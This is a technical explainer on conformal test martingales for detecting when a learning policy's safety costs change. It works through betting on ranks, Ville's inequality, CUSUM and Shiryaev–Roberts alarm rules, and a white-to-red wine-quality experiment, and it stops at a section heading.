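# Conformal test martingales for detecting when a learning policy breaks exchangeability

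## Why policy updates undermine cost bounds, and how betting on ranks can reveal it

A conformal test martingale is a statistical procedure that checks, one observation at a time, whether a stream of data has stopped behaving as it did before. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets on how it will rank among the earlier ones. While nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the game is fair, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a change. The procedure comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from ranks alone and so doesn't assume the data's distribution has a particular shape.

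Such a check is useful for a policy that keeps learning after deployment. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, such as the controller of a self-driving car. Each complete run of the policy, called an episode, ends in one safety cost, which is a number or a yes/no violation that measures the harm done. From the costs of past episodes, an operator can compute a limit that the next cost will stay below with, say, 95% probability. This per-episode guarantee depends on past episodes being representative of the next one, and there is good reason to doubt that they are when the policy keeps changing itself.

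### A bound from earlier costs

Suppose the operator has n past costs and accepts a probability α that the next cost exceeds the bound. The split conformal method sorts the n costs and uses the k-th smallest as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 past costs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest. With nine past costs and α = 10%, it is the largest of the nine. With fewer than nine past costs and the same α, k is larger than n, so the method gives no finite bound.

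The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents the method for prediction problems. It is called "split" because one half of the data trains a model and the other half supplies the errors that the method sorts. A safety cost needs no such model, because the cost itself can serve as the score, the single number that the method computes from an episode and ranks.

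The guarantee requires the costs to be exchangeable, meaning that they have the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are the main example. For exchangeable costs without ties, the proof takes three lines:

1. The next cost is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among all n + 1 costs, since no position in the sequence is special.
2. The next cost stays at or below the bound exactly when its rank is k or lower.
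3. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k.

Ties can only raise the probability. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so the method works for costs that nobody knows how to model.

The probability in line 3 averages over the past costs as well as the next one. An operator who happens to draw 99 unusually mild episodes will get a bound that is too low, and the next cost will exceed it more than 5% of the time. This is ordinary sampling error, and it shrinks as n grows. A failure of line 1 is more serious, because more data of the same kind do not repair it. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) traces the whole guarantee to the uniform rank of the new score, and notes that intervening on a patient's treatment shifts the data and can make the guarantee fail. A policy update is the same kind of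 intervention.

### What an update does to the costs

An update can leave the distribution of costs unchanged, for example when the new policy takes a different route but collides as rarely and as gently as the old one. It can also shift the distribution once, to a new, stable level. If the policy learns after every episode, the distribution can shift continually. The guarantee holds only if the update leaves the distribution unchanged.

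How often costs exceed the bound after an update depends on how much the update shifts them. Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution (many small ones, a few large) with mean 1, and there are enough past episodes to place the 95% bound accurately, at about 3.0. An update that raises the mean to 1.5 increases the share of episodes above the bound from 5% to 13.6%, and the share stays there until someone computes a new bound. If the mean instead grows by 1% per episode, the share reaches roughly the same level after about 40 episodes and 33% after 100. If an update makes every episode safer, the old bound still holds but is higher than necessary. The operator cannot learn this from the three lines above, because they no longer apply after an update, whether costs rise or fall.

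*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) addresses continual change, which statisticians call drift. Its method uses a weighted quantile to reduce the resulting loss of coverage.

A learning policy can cause the shift through its own success. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a car planning a path past a pedestrian. The car keeps clear of a zone around the pedestrian's predicted path, and a conformal quantile of past prediction errors sets the zone's radius. If the errors are small, the radius shrinks and the car can drive more boldly. But pedestrians react to bolder driving, so data on people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with data on people crossing in front of an accelerating one. The new data then change the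 radius, which changes the driving again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues conclude that every policy update violates exchangeability in this setting. That is right where the surroundings react to the policy, but too strong as a general rule, since an update that draws no reaction may leave the costs unchanged. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which concerns two families of controllers for robots, states with similar caution that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid for that policy but not directly valid for the next.

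Dependence between episodes can break exchangeability too, even if each episode taken alone has the same distribution of costs. For example, suppose each episode has a 0.9 probability of repeating the previous result, whether that was a violation or a safe episode, and half of all episodes are violations in the long run. The sequence violation, violation, safe has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.5%, while violation, safe, violation has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%. Both sequences contain two violations and one safe episode, so they would be equally likely if the episodes were exchangeable. A learning policy naturally produces such dependence because each update uses the episodes before it.

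Some dependence between costs is harmless. Suppose every episode takes place in the same city, and nobody knows beforehand how dangerous its traffic is. A high cost in the first episode then makes a high cost in the second more likely, but the order of the costs still carries no information, so they remain exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is, under very mild conditions, a mixture of this type, in which one distribution is picked at random at the start and all values are then drawn independently from it.

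*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) proves that conformal bounds are possible without exchangeability for any joint distribution with a density, including those with sequential dependence. But the fully general form requires knowing that density, and its computing time grows with the factorial of the number of observations. An operator who has neither the density nor the computing time has to use the costs to check whether exchangeability still holds.

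### Turning ranks into p-values

The test works with the same ranks as the bound. Let s_1, ..., s_n be the scores of the first n episodes, the newest included. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, define the conformal p-value of episode n as

p_n = (number of scores below s_n + θ_n × number of scores equal to s_n) / n

where θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The count of equal scores always includes s_n itself. A value near 1 means an unusually costly episode. (Many works count the scores above the new one instead, so that unusual episodes get values near 0. Nothing of substance depends on this.)

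Tie-breaking matters most for yes/no costs. Suppose ten episodes have run, and only the tenth and one earlier episode were violations. Eight scores are below the newest and two are equal to it, counting the newest itself, so p is (8 + 2θ)/10 and can fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1.

The central theorem is that exchangeable data give p-values that are independent of one another and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Uniformity follows as in line 1 of the earlier proof, because the newest score is equally likely to have any of the n ranks and θ spreads the n possible values evenly over the interval. Independence is more surprising, because every score is reused as a point of comparison in all later episodes. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who credit the result to a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, prove it by looking at how each p-value depends on the order of the scores.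 The p-value of episode 10 depends on the order in which the first ten scores arrived, but the p-value of episode 11 depends on which scores those were and not on their order. Knowing all the later p-values therefore gives no information about the earlier one.

This independence lets an operator test after every episode, reusing the same data without a statistical penalty. It requires the reference set, the episodes against which each new score is ranked, to grow with each episode. If every new score is ranked against the same fixed set, the p-values all depend on that set's peculiarities and are no longer independent.

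### Betting against uniformity

A betting function turns each p-value into a multiplier of the gambler's wealth. It must never be negative, and it must average 1 when p is uniform, which makes the game fair. The simplest useful choice is a straight line:

multiplier = 1 + e(p − 1/2)

Since a uniform p averages 1/2, the multiplier averages 1 for any e. Values of e between −2 and 2 keep it from going below zero. A positive e is a bet on high p-values, hence on rising costs, and a negative e is a bet on falling costs. With e = 0 the gambler sits out the round. (Some authors write the line as 1 + ε(2p − 1), where ε is half of e.)

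Wealth after n episodes is the product of the n multipliers. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. Wealth from bets on conformal p-values is called a conformal test martingale.

The gambler may change e between episodes based on past p-values, but not on the raw costs. If the first cost was very large, the second will probably rank below it, so a gambler who saw the first cost could bet on a low p-value and profit even though nothing had changed. *Testing Randomness Online* (Vovk, 2021), a review of the field, makes the stronger point that if the gambler sees every observation, the only process that is fair under all exchangeable distributions is a constant one, so the test is possible because it discards everything except ranks.

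An operator can choose the wealth at which to raise an alarm by using an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a, for any a between 0 and 1. Raising the alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 1% over the whole life of the system.

In the proof, the gambler quits as soon as wealth reaches 1/a and keeps the money. A fair game stays fair under any quitting rule that depends only on the past, so the gambler's average wealth at any episode N is still 1. Runs in which the gambler has quit by then contribute at least 1/a times their probability to this average, and the other runs contribute zero or more because wealth is never negative. Hence 1/a times the probability of having quit is at most 1, so that probability is at most a. This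 holds for every N, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/a is also at most a.

Without the quitting rule, the same reasoning gives Markov's inequality, which limits the probability of high wealth only at a single episode fixed in advance. An operator who checked the wealth after every episode would then have to add up the error probabilities of all the checks. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy observe in *A generalisation of Ville's inequality to monotonic lower bounds and thresholds* that essentially all methods for continuous monitoring rely on Ville's inequality, because it avoids this sum.

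The inequality is loose because wealth usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. The lecture notes *Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) tighten the bound by dividing it by the average overshoot factor. With e = 2, a single bet can at most double the gambler's wealth, so this factor is between 1 and 2, and the true false-alarm probability at a threshold of 100 is between 0.5% and 1%.

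### An example by hand

The policy updates after nine episodes, and the gambler starts betting at the tenth, with e = 2. The tenth cost is higher than the previous nine, and only its own score equals it, so p = (9 + θ)/10, which averages 0.95. At that average, the multiplier is 1 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.9.

If eight such episodes come in a row, wealth goes 1.9, 3.6, 6.9, 13.0, 24.8, 47.0, 89.4, 169.8. It passes 100 at the eighth. Strictly speaking, 0.95 belongs to the tenth episode alone: if each later cost sets a new record against a growing reference set, the multipliers creep up towards 1.94 and wealth ends near 187, but the alarm still comes at the eighth. (Costs that merely jump to a higher level will not all set records, because they also compete with each other, and this contamination of the reference set slows the growth.)

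With nine past costs, the 90% bound was the largest of the nine, so the tenth episode also exceeded the bound. That alone is weak evidence of a change, because it happens one time in ten when nothing has changed. Under the same condition, eight new records in a row have a probability of about one in a billion. The 1% in Ville's inequality is much larger because it limits the total probability of all the paths by which wealth could ever reach 100, and this run of records is one of them.

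A bet that is too large can lose money even when costs have risen. When the earlier exponential costs, whose mean rises from 1 to 1.5, are ranked against a large stock of old episodes, the new p-values average 0.6 and a multiplier with e = 2 averages 1.2. But wealth is the product of the multipliers, so its long-run growth depends on their average logarithm, which is −0.066. The gambler loses about 6% per episode because the occasional low p-value wipes out most of the stake. With a smaller bet, e = 1, the average logarithm is +0.052, and wealth reaches 100 after just under 90 episodes.

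Vovk shows that the expected logarithm is highest when the betting function equals the actual density of the p-values. The growth rate is then the KL divergence between that density and the uniform one, which is the average log-likelihood ratio. In the example, this is 0.095 per episode, so wealth takes about 49 episodes to reach 100. Operators don't know the density beforehand, so practical methods hedge across several bets. The Simple Jumper, which Vovk and colleagues use, divides the initial wealth equally among bets with e = −1, 0 and 1. Before every episode, it pools 1% of the total wealth and redistributes it equally, so that every bet keeps some money and wealth can move between bets if the p-values shift in the other direction.

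Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) points out in *Betting on Moments* that straight-line bets respond only to a shift in the mean of the p-values. Suppose an update makes a policy more erratic, with more very mild episodes and more very bad ones. The p-values then cluster near both 0 and 1, but their mean stays at 1/2, so the Simple Jumper may miss the change, even though it could be the worst kind for safety. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved betting functions, built from the polynomial 6p² − 6p + 1 and others of higher degree, to catch changes in spread and skew.

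Betting on conformal p-values goes back to Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003), in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*. They tried it on a standard collection of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and one of their martingales multiplied its initial wealth by more than 10^18. Vovk later repeated the experiment and added a control in which the digits were randomly shuffled, making them exchangeable by construction. Wealth ended at 4.7 × 10^18 on the 9,298 digits in their original order and at 0.014 on the shuffled digits. A gambler who keeps betting on exchangeable data typically loses money like this, and has to earn it back before a later change can raise the alarm.

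### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm is evidence that the scores are not exchangeable, but ranks cannot show whether the change is harmful because they carry no information about the size of the costs. If nine costs lie between 1.00 and 1.09, a tenth cost of 1.10 and a tenth cost of 1,000 produce the same p-value. A gambler who also bets on falling costs can even build up wealth when the policy has become safer.

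Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well and whose risk is easier to predict, a standard martingale can raise an unnecessary alarm because the data have changed. One response is to test for harm directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a sequential test that reacts only to a rise in a risk measure chosen by the user. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise describes a method that tests for an excessive loss of performance compared with normal conditions. Prinster and colleagues consider such direct tests generally less efficient than martingales in speed of detection, use of data or computation.

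The cause of a run of high p-values is also uncertain. It could be the last policy update, an earlier one, a change in the environment unrelated to the policy, or dependence between episodes without any shift. An operator who rolls back the latest update because of an alarm is therefore guessing at the cause, though the guess may be reasonable.

The time of the alarm also does not reveal the changepoint, the last episode before the distribution changed. With e = 2, wealth can at most double per episode, so a gambler who still has the initial unit needs at least seven episodes to reach 100, and one whose wealth has fallen to 0.01 needs at least fourteen. Real delays can be far longer. Vovk ran several conformal martingales on 740 records of absence from work at a Brazilian courier company, and they detected the departure from exchangeability only near the end, from about the 650th record at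 the earliest. This delay matters for a safety bound because every episode between the changepoint and the alarm runs under a guarantee that no longer holds.

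## A wine-quality predictor: setting the alarm threshold

The delay between changepoint and alarm depends partly on the rule that turns wealth into an alarm. In 2021, Vovk and colleagues compared the three standard rules in an experiment where a model trained to grade white wines was switched to red ones. The model doesn't keep learning, so its own updates don't cause the change. But the experimenters know exactly where the changepoint is, so they can measure the delay, and the rules work for any stream of conformal p-values, including those from safety costs.

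### White wines, then red

The Wine Quality dataset contains 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. Each wine has eleven measured properties, such as residual sugar and alcohol, and a quality grade between 0 and 10 (mostly 4 to 7). Vovk and colleagues trained on 3,299 of the white wines. They used the other 1,599, chosen at random, as a test without a change in the data, and the red wines as a test with one. When Hallberg Szabadváry repeated the experiment with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, its typical error rose from 0.49 grade points on white wines to 0.81 on red.

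A model usually makes smaller errors on the wines it was trained on than on new ones. Ranking new errors against training errors would therefore raise alarms even if nothing had changed. To avoid this, Vovk and colleagues split the training wines at random into three folds of about 1,100. For each fold, they

1. trained a model on the other two folds;
2. computed a score for every wine in the remaining fold, in random order, and then for every wine in the test set;
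3. ranked each score among all the scores so far, and bet on the resulting p-values.

This gives three wealth processes for each test set. The main score is the signed error, the true grade minus the predicted grade.

The Simple Jumper betting strategy keeps one account for each of the bets e = −1, 0 and 1. For each new p-value p, it makes the usual 1% redistribution among the accounts, then multiplies each account by 1 + e(p − 1/2), using that account's e. Wealth is the total of the three accounts.

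Suppose the first three p-values are all 0.9, so that the multipliers are 0.6, 1 and 1.4. After the first p-value, the accounts hold 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47, and total wealth is still 1 because the gain on high values offsets the loss on low ones. The account betting on high values now holds the most money, so the second and third p-values raise wealth to 1.11 and then 1.32. The algorithm moves towards the winning bet without anyone choosing it.

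On the red wines, all three processes that used the random forest's signed error began to rise sharply soon after the changepoint and reached a wealth of around 10^70. On the white test wines, wealth declined.

### Three alarm rules

Write S_n for wealth after n observations, with S_0 = 1, and c for the threshold. The rules raise an alarm at the first n for which

- Ville: S_n ≥ c
- CUSUM: the largest of the ratios S_n/S_0, S_n/S_1, ..., S_n/S_(n−1) is at least c
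- Shiryaev–Roberts: the sum of the same ratios is at least c

The ratio S_n/S_i is the current wealth of a gambler who started with one unit after observation i. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") uses the largest of these ratios over all earlier starting times, while Shiryaev–Roberts uses their sum. For example, if wealth goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1, it ends where it started, and Ville's rule compares 1 with the threshold. The ratios are 1, 2, 4 and 2, so CUSUM compares 4 with its threshold and Shiryaev–Roberts compares 9.

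Ewan Page proposed CUSUM in 1954, and Shiryaev and Roberts published their rule separately in the 1960s. In these rules, the bet is usually the likelihood ratio between a known old distribution and a known new one, but the conformal versions don't require knowing either distribution.

The rules control different errors. Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm probability, the chance of ever raising an alarm when nothing has changed, to 1/c. For the other two rules, *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) proves a lower limit on the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. The proof uses an investor who puts one new unit into the game before every observation. The total value of these investments is the Shiryaev–Roberts sum. Because the game is fair, the average value at the alarm equals the average number of units invested, which is the average number of observations.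 That value is always at least c, so the average run length is at least c too. (The full proof also covers runs with no alarm.) CUSUM has the same guarantee because the largest ratio can't exceed the sum, so it never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts at the same threshold.

Vovk shows that if the operator restarts the rule after each alarm, false alarms make up at most a fraction 1/c of all observations in the long run. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman later studied how quickly CUSUM detects a change, as well as its false alarms, in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024).

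No rule can have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite average run length. If the false-alarm probability is 1%, then 99% of runs without a change never produce an alarm, so the average run length is infinite. A rule with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend limiting the false-alarm probability where a false alarm would be unacceptably harmful, and the average run length where an occasional one is tolerable. A false alarm that grounds a fleet of robots is closer to the first case, and one that triggers a minor recalibration is closer to the second.

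A long average run length does not by itself make early false alarms unlikely. A rule that raised an alarm at the first observation half of the time, and otherwise waited for two million observations, would have an average of about a million. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also limit the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations to m/c. The investor's game gives the same limit for the conformal Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM rules. The investor has put in at most m units by then, so the average value is at most m, and each run that has raised an alarm contributes at least c to that average. With a threshold of a million, the probability of a false alarm in the first 10,000 observations is at most 1%.

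An alarm rule can also combine many starting times while limiting the false-alarm probability. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the starting times weights that add up to at most 1 and raises an alarm when the weighted sum reaches 1/α. Late starting times get very little weight, so bets that begin then have to grow more to raise the alarm. The software package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) offers such a mixture alongside Ville's rule, and its example sets both thresholds at 1,000, which limits the false-alarm probability to 0.1%.

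### How the score affects the delay

To compare rules and scores, Vovk and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 white wines for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 red wines after the changepoint. The table gives the median detection delay, counted in wines, and the range covering the middle half of the simulations under Ville's rule.

| Score | Predictor | Ville, c = 100 | Range (Ville) | CUSUM, c = 10,000 | Shiryaev–Roberts, c = 1,000,000 |
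|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Neural network | 55 | 44–72 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error | Random forest | 70 | 56–87 | 68 | 64 |
| Signed error | Nearest neighbour | 92 | 69–138 | 93 | 86 |
| Signed error | Support vector regression | 156 | 100–294 | 156 | 142 |
| Absolute error | Neural network | 88 | 62–143 | 88 | 81 |
| Absolute error | Nearest neighbour | 192 | 114–416 | 188 | 172 |
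| Absolute error | Random forest | 222 | 131–538 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error | Support vector regression | 720 | 300–no alarm | 721 | 562 |
| Rank among the trees' predictions | Random forest | 199 | 133–375 | 196 | 177 |
| Distance to nearest training wine | None | 29 | 26–32 | 29 | 27 |

Although the thresholds differ by factors of 100, the choice of rule hardly matters here, probably because the gambler loses money during calibration. At the rate of loss in the authors' simulations, wealth falls to about 0.02 over 1,000 white wines, so it has to grow about 5,000-fold to reach Ville's threshold of 100. CUSUM requires a 10,000-fold rise from the lowest point, which is only about twice as much. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum has over a thousand terms by then, so it reaches its threshold of a million when they average a little under a thousand.

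The choice of score affects the delay much more. Using the absolute error instead of the signed error lengthens the median delay from 55 to 88 wines for the neural network and from 70 to 222 for the random forest. With support vector regression, which fits a smooth function to the grades, at least a quarter of the simulations using the absolute error never raised an alarm.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose the errors on white wines are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the change shifts them all up by 0.5. Ranked against a large stock of old errors, the signed errors then have an average p-value of 0.72. The average for the absolute errors is only 0.56, because some errors that used to be large and negative are now small. The Simple Jumper martingale grows when the average p-value moves away from 0.5, so it grows much more slowly on the absolute errors. A safety cost already has a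 direction, since higher is worse, so an operator can avoid this problem by ranking the cost itself rather than its distance from a typical value.

The score that detects a change fastest isn't necessarily the best. The distance to the nearest training wine detects the change after 29 wines because red wines are chemically different. It doesn't depend on grades or predictions, so it would do the same even if the model graded the red wines perfectly. Scores based on errors are slower, but Vovk and colleagues point out that they don't raise an alarm when the model still predicts well on the new inputs, in which case there is no reason to retrain. Of the four predictors in their experiment, the neural network lost the most accuracy on the red wines, and its signed error also gave the fastest growth in wealth. For a robot, the analogous choice is between scoring how unusual its surroundings are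 and scoring the harm it does.

These delays come from a large and sudden change, so they are a poor guide to delays under gradual drift. If the wealth is slow to start rising after a change, it may also never reach the threshold, because the new observations keep joining the reference set. With the random forest's absolute error, one of the three wealth processes stopped rising around observation 2,000, about 900 red wines after the changepoint. By then red wines made up almost half of the reference set, and further red wines were no longer unusual enough to keep the wealth rising.

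### Planning for a million observations

Vovk and colleagues turn the rules into two retraining schedules. Both start with a target lifespan for the model, such as a million observations, and use the three folds. The model that makes the actual predictions trains on all the data, and the three fold models only monitor for a change.

Under the variable schedule, the operator sets no retraining date in advance and retrains as soon as two of the three wealth processes reach 100 or two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts sums reach a million. The average run length of one such sum is at least a million observations when nothing changes, but individual runs vary widely. In 100,000 simulations of a single sum, the run length averaged 1.125 million observations, with a standard deviation of 1.123 million and a median of 781,000. A quarter of the runs ended before 320,000 observations, and another quarter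 lasted beyond 1.561 million.

These figures closely match an exponential distribution, in which a false alarm is equally likely at every moment, however long the model has run. If retraining takes weeks of preparation, an operator can't plan for when a false alarm will come.

The fixed schedule is for such operators. They retrain after a million observations, and earlier only if two of the three wealth processes reach 100 or two of the three CUSUM statistics reach 400,000.

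The threshold of 400,000 comes from simulation. When nothing has changed, conformal p-values are uniform whatever the data are, so they can be simulated with a random number generator. Vovk and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs of a million p-values each and recorded the highest CUSUM value in each run. This maximum stayed below about 348,000 in 99% of runs. Because that percentile is an estimate, they looked for a round threshold with some margin. At 350,000, 969 runs raised a false alarm, and the 99.9% confidence interval for the false-alarm probability went up to 1.08%. At 400,000, 820 runs raised a false alarm, and the interval was 0.73% to 0.92%, entirely below 1%.

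Setting the threshold by simulation makes the alarm much more sensitive. The proven limit of m/c on the false-alarm probability would require a threshold of 100 million, 250 times the simulated one, to keep that probability to 1% over a million observations. But the simulated threshold is valid only for the betting algorithm and lifespan used in the simulation, so an operator who changes either must run the simulation again.

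The total false-alarm probability under the fixed schedule is at most 3%. Each of the three wealth processes has at most a 1% probability of ever reaching 100 if there is no change, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03. Retraining requires two of them to reach 100, which has a probability of at most half of 0.03, or 1.5%. The same calculation gives 1.5% for the CUSUM statistics. The calculation doesn't require the three folds to be independent, which matters because all three process the same test observations.

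### Why Ville's rule fails late

The schedules need a second rule because the gambler keeps losing while the data distribution stays the same. In the simulations, the Simple Jumper's median wealth after a million uniform p-values was 10^−1720, and the middle half of the runs ended between 10^−1732 and 10^−1708. The game is still fair because expected wealth is exactly 1, but that expectation depends on runs so rare that none appeared among the 100,000 simulated.

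The loss is about 0.4% per observation, but it compounds. If the distribution changes after a million observations, wealth must grow by a factor of 10^1722 to reach Ville's threshold of 100. The Simple Jumper can multiply its wealth by at most 1.5 per observation, so this would take almost 9,800 observations even if every p-value were 1. With the neural network's signed error, the CUSUM ratio took about 14 wines to grow tenfold. At that pace, Ville's rule would need roughly 24,000 observations, while CUSUM would need fewer than 80 to reach its threshold of 400,000. Ville's rule would still meet its false-alarm guarantee, but mostly because it could hardly raise any alarm by then.

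Such small numbers also cause a practical problem. The smallest positive number in standard computer arithmetic is about 5 × 10^−324, and the Simple Jumper's wealth reaches it shortly before the 200,000th observation. A program that computes the ratios from stored wealth then gives wrong results. Both statistics have a simple update that avoids this. If g is the newest multiplier, S_n/S_(n−1), then

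- new CUSUM value = g × (the old value or 1, whichever is larger)
- new Shiryaev–Roberts value = g × (old value + 1)

The CUSUM update also erases any loss that takes the value below 1, because the next bet then starts again from 1.

CUSUM's constant threshold of 400,000 is needlessly high when only a few thousand observations have passed. Vovk and colleagues therefore propose a rising threshold of 4n at observation n, which raised a false alarm in 793 of 100,000 simulated runs. They find that Ville's rule is the most sensitive up to about observation 1,000, the rising threshold from there to 100,000, and the constant threshold after that. A robot that completes a few thousand episodes between major revisions would spend most of its time in the middle range, for which neither of the two basic schedules has a good rule. Vovk and colleagues note that an operator could even use the rising threshold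 alone.

They also suggest resetting wealth to 1 when the calibration fold ends, because the random shuffling guarantees that the fold is exchangeable. They call the improvement marginal, but if wealth has fallen to about 0.02 by then, the reset cuts the growth needed to trigger Ville's rule by a factor of 50, which matters when the whole delay is 55 observations.

### Keeping raw data out of the alarm rule

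A gambler who sees the raw costs can make money even when nothing has changed, so the bets may depend only on past p-values. The operator's decision about when to stop must also depend only on the p-values so far. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) simulated independent yes/no data with a constant 30% probability of a one, and stopped each run at the first five zeros in a row. Average wealth at stopping was 1.39 over 10,000 runs, but it would have been at most 1 if the stopping time had depended only on p-values. A row of zeros pushes the p-values to one side, so this rule tends to stop just after the bet has done well.

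Choe and Ramdas prove that a probability bound like Ville's holds however often an operator looks at the data, because it already covers every moment when the operator might look. Someone who watches the robot all day can still use Ville's rule, provided that the threshold, the scores and the bets don't depend on what that person sees.

The guarantee on the average run length can fail if the alarm rule is altered. Its proof requires the investor's game to be fair at the stopping time, which holds when that time depends only on the p-values. Suppose an operator raises an alarm when the Shiryaev–Roberts sum reaches a million or when two crashes happen in a row. The second condition uses raw data, so the guarantee no longer covers the combined rule, which can raise false alarms far more often than once in a million episodes. There may still be good reasons to stop the robot after two crashes.

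Scores that adapt to raw data can make the test invalid. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that is 0 for values that have already occurred and 1 for all others. With continuous data, the newest observation always scores 1 and all earlier ones score 0, so every p-value is close to 1 and the gambler's wealth grows even though the data are exchangeable. Their own method also learns its score during monitoring, but only from earlier ranks.

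A test that is fair even to someone who sees all the data would not work here, because its wealth stays constant. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) shows that allowing games unfavourable to the gambler doesn't help. Choe and Ramdas offer a compromise for operators who want to use the raw data to decide when to read the wealth as evidence. Their method converts the highest wealth so far into a smaller number that remains valid whenever the operator chooses to read it. Under their default conversion, a maximum of 10,000 becomes about 118.

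### Betting on more than the mean

All the delays so far come from straight-line bets on the mean of the p-values. The Legendre Jumper of Hallberg Szabadváry combines these with the curved bets, and takes its name from the Legendre polynomials that define both. Its simplest combined form multiplies wealth by

(1 + a(2p − 1)) × (1 + b(6p² − 6p + 1))

where a is the stake on a shift in the mean and b the stake on a change in spread. A positive b pays when p-values gather near 0 and 1, and a negative b when they gather near 1/2. Since the product of the two polynomials averages zero for a uniform p, the game is fair for any stakes fixed beforehand. Two separate jumpers choose a and b. Each keeps accounts for five stakes from −1/2 to 1/2, and its current stake is the average of these, weighted by the money in each account. Running them separately avoids having to divide the money among all 25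 combinations of stakes.

Hallberg Szabadváry repeated the wine experiment with a random forest and the absolute error, using 1,000 random splits and three folds for each. Under Ville's rule, the median delays were:

| Threshold | Mean only | Mean and spread | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 83 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 125 | 112 | 10.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 165 | 141 | 14.5% |

These delays aren't comparable with the 222 wines in the earlier table, because the data split and the set of stakes differ. At the usual threshold of 100, the gain is three wines, which hardly justifies a more complicated algorithm for this kind of change. The gain increases with the threshold because the extra bet makes the capital grow faster, and a higher threshold gives that difference longer to build up. The extra bet helps more with changes that leave the mean of the p-values unchanged. On simulated p-values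 that clustered near 0 and 1 while their mean stayed at 1/2, the straight-line bets lost capital, while the capital from the curved bets grew exponentially.

Adding the extra bet also loses more wealth while nothing changes. In another test, with a different score and all the wines in random order, wealth fell to 10^−8.4 over 4,898 observations with bets on the mean alone and to 10^−14.6 with bets on both. Hallberg Szabadváry describes these declines as slight, but under Ville's rule the combined bet's wealth would then have to grow by a factor about a million times larger than with bets on the mean alone to raise an alarm.

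His recommended default is a composite that averages five versions of the algorithm, which share money between accounts at different rates. One version shares everything equally before each observation, so its bets cancel and its wealth stays at 1. The composite's wealth can therefore never fall below 1/5. But that 1/5 never grows either, and the other four versions must still earn back their own losses before the composite's wealth can reach 100.

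## Simulated streams: how long detection takes when the change comes late

In the wine simulations, the change came after 1,000 observations. A robot may complete far more episodes before an update changes its costs, and with some betting methods the detection delay grows in proportion to the number of episodes before the change. Simulated streams are useful for studying late changes because the experimenter chooses the changepoint and the cost distributions before and after it, and can compare each delay with the shortest possible delay.

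### A speed limit for every test

Suppose an operator knows the old and new cost distributions and starts testing at the moment of the change. Even then, detection takes time. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that a test with a false-alarm probability of at most α needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / KL

episodes to raise the alarm, where KL is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Each new episode adds KL to the log-likelihood ratio on average. The alarm has to be certain after a change but have a probability of at most α without one, and an average log-likelihood ratio below ln(1/α) cannot produce such a difference.

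For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 whose means differ by μ, KL is μ²/2. A shift of 1.2 gives a KL of 0.72 per episode, so a test with a false-alarm probability α of 1% needs at least 6.4 episodes on average. A shift of 0.2 gives 0.02, which raises the minimum to 230. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, which multiplies the likelihood ratios and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, gets closer to the theoretical minimum as α shrinks.

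The choice of score can raise the minimum delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that turning an episode into a score never increases the KL divergence, and leaves it unchanged only if the score still determines the likelihood ratio. Suppose the operator records only whether the cost exceeded 1.645, as it did in 5% of the old episodes. After a shift of 1.2, it does so in 33%. The KL divergence between these two rates is 0.38, so the minimum delay rises from 6.4 episodes to 12.

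### The best bet for a known shift

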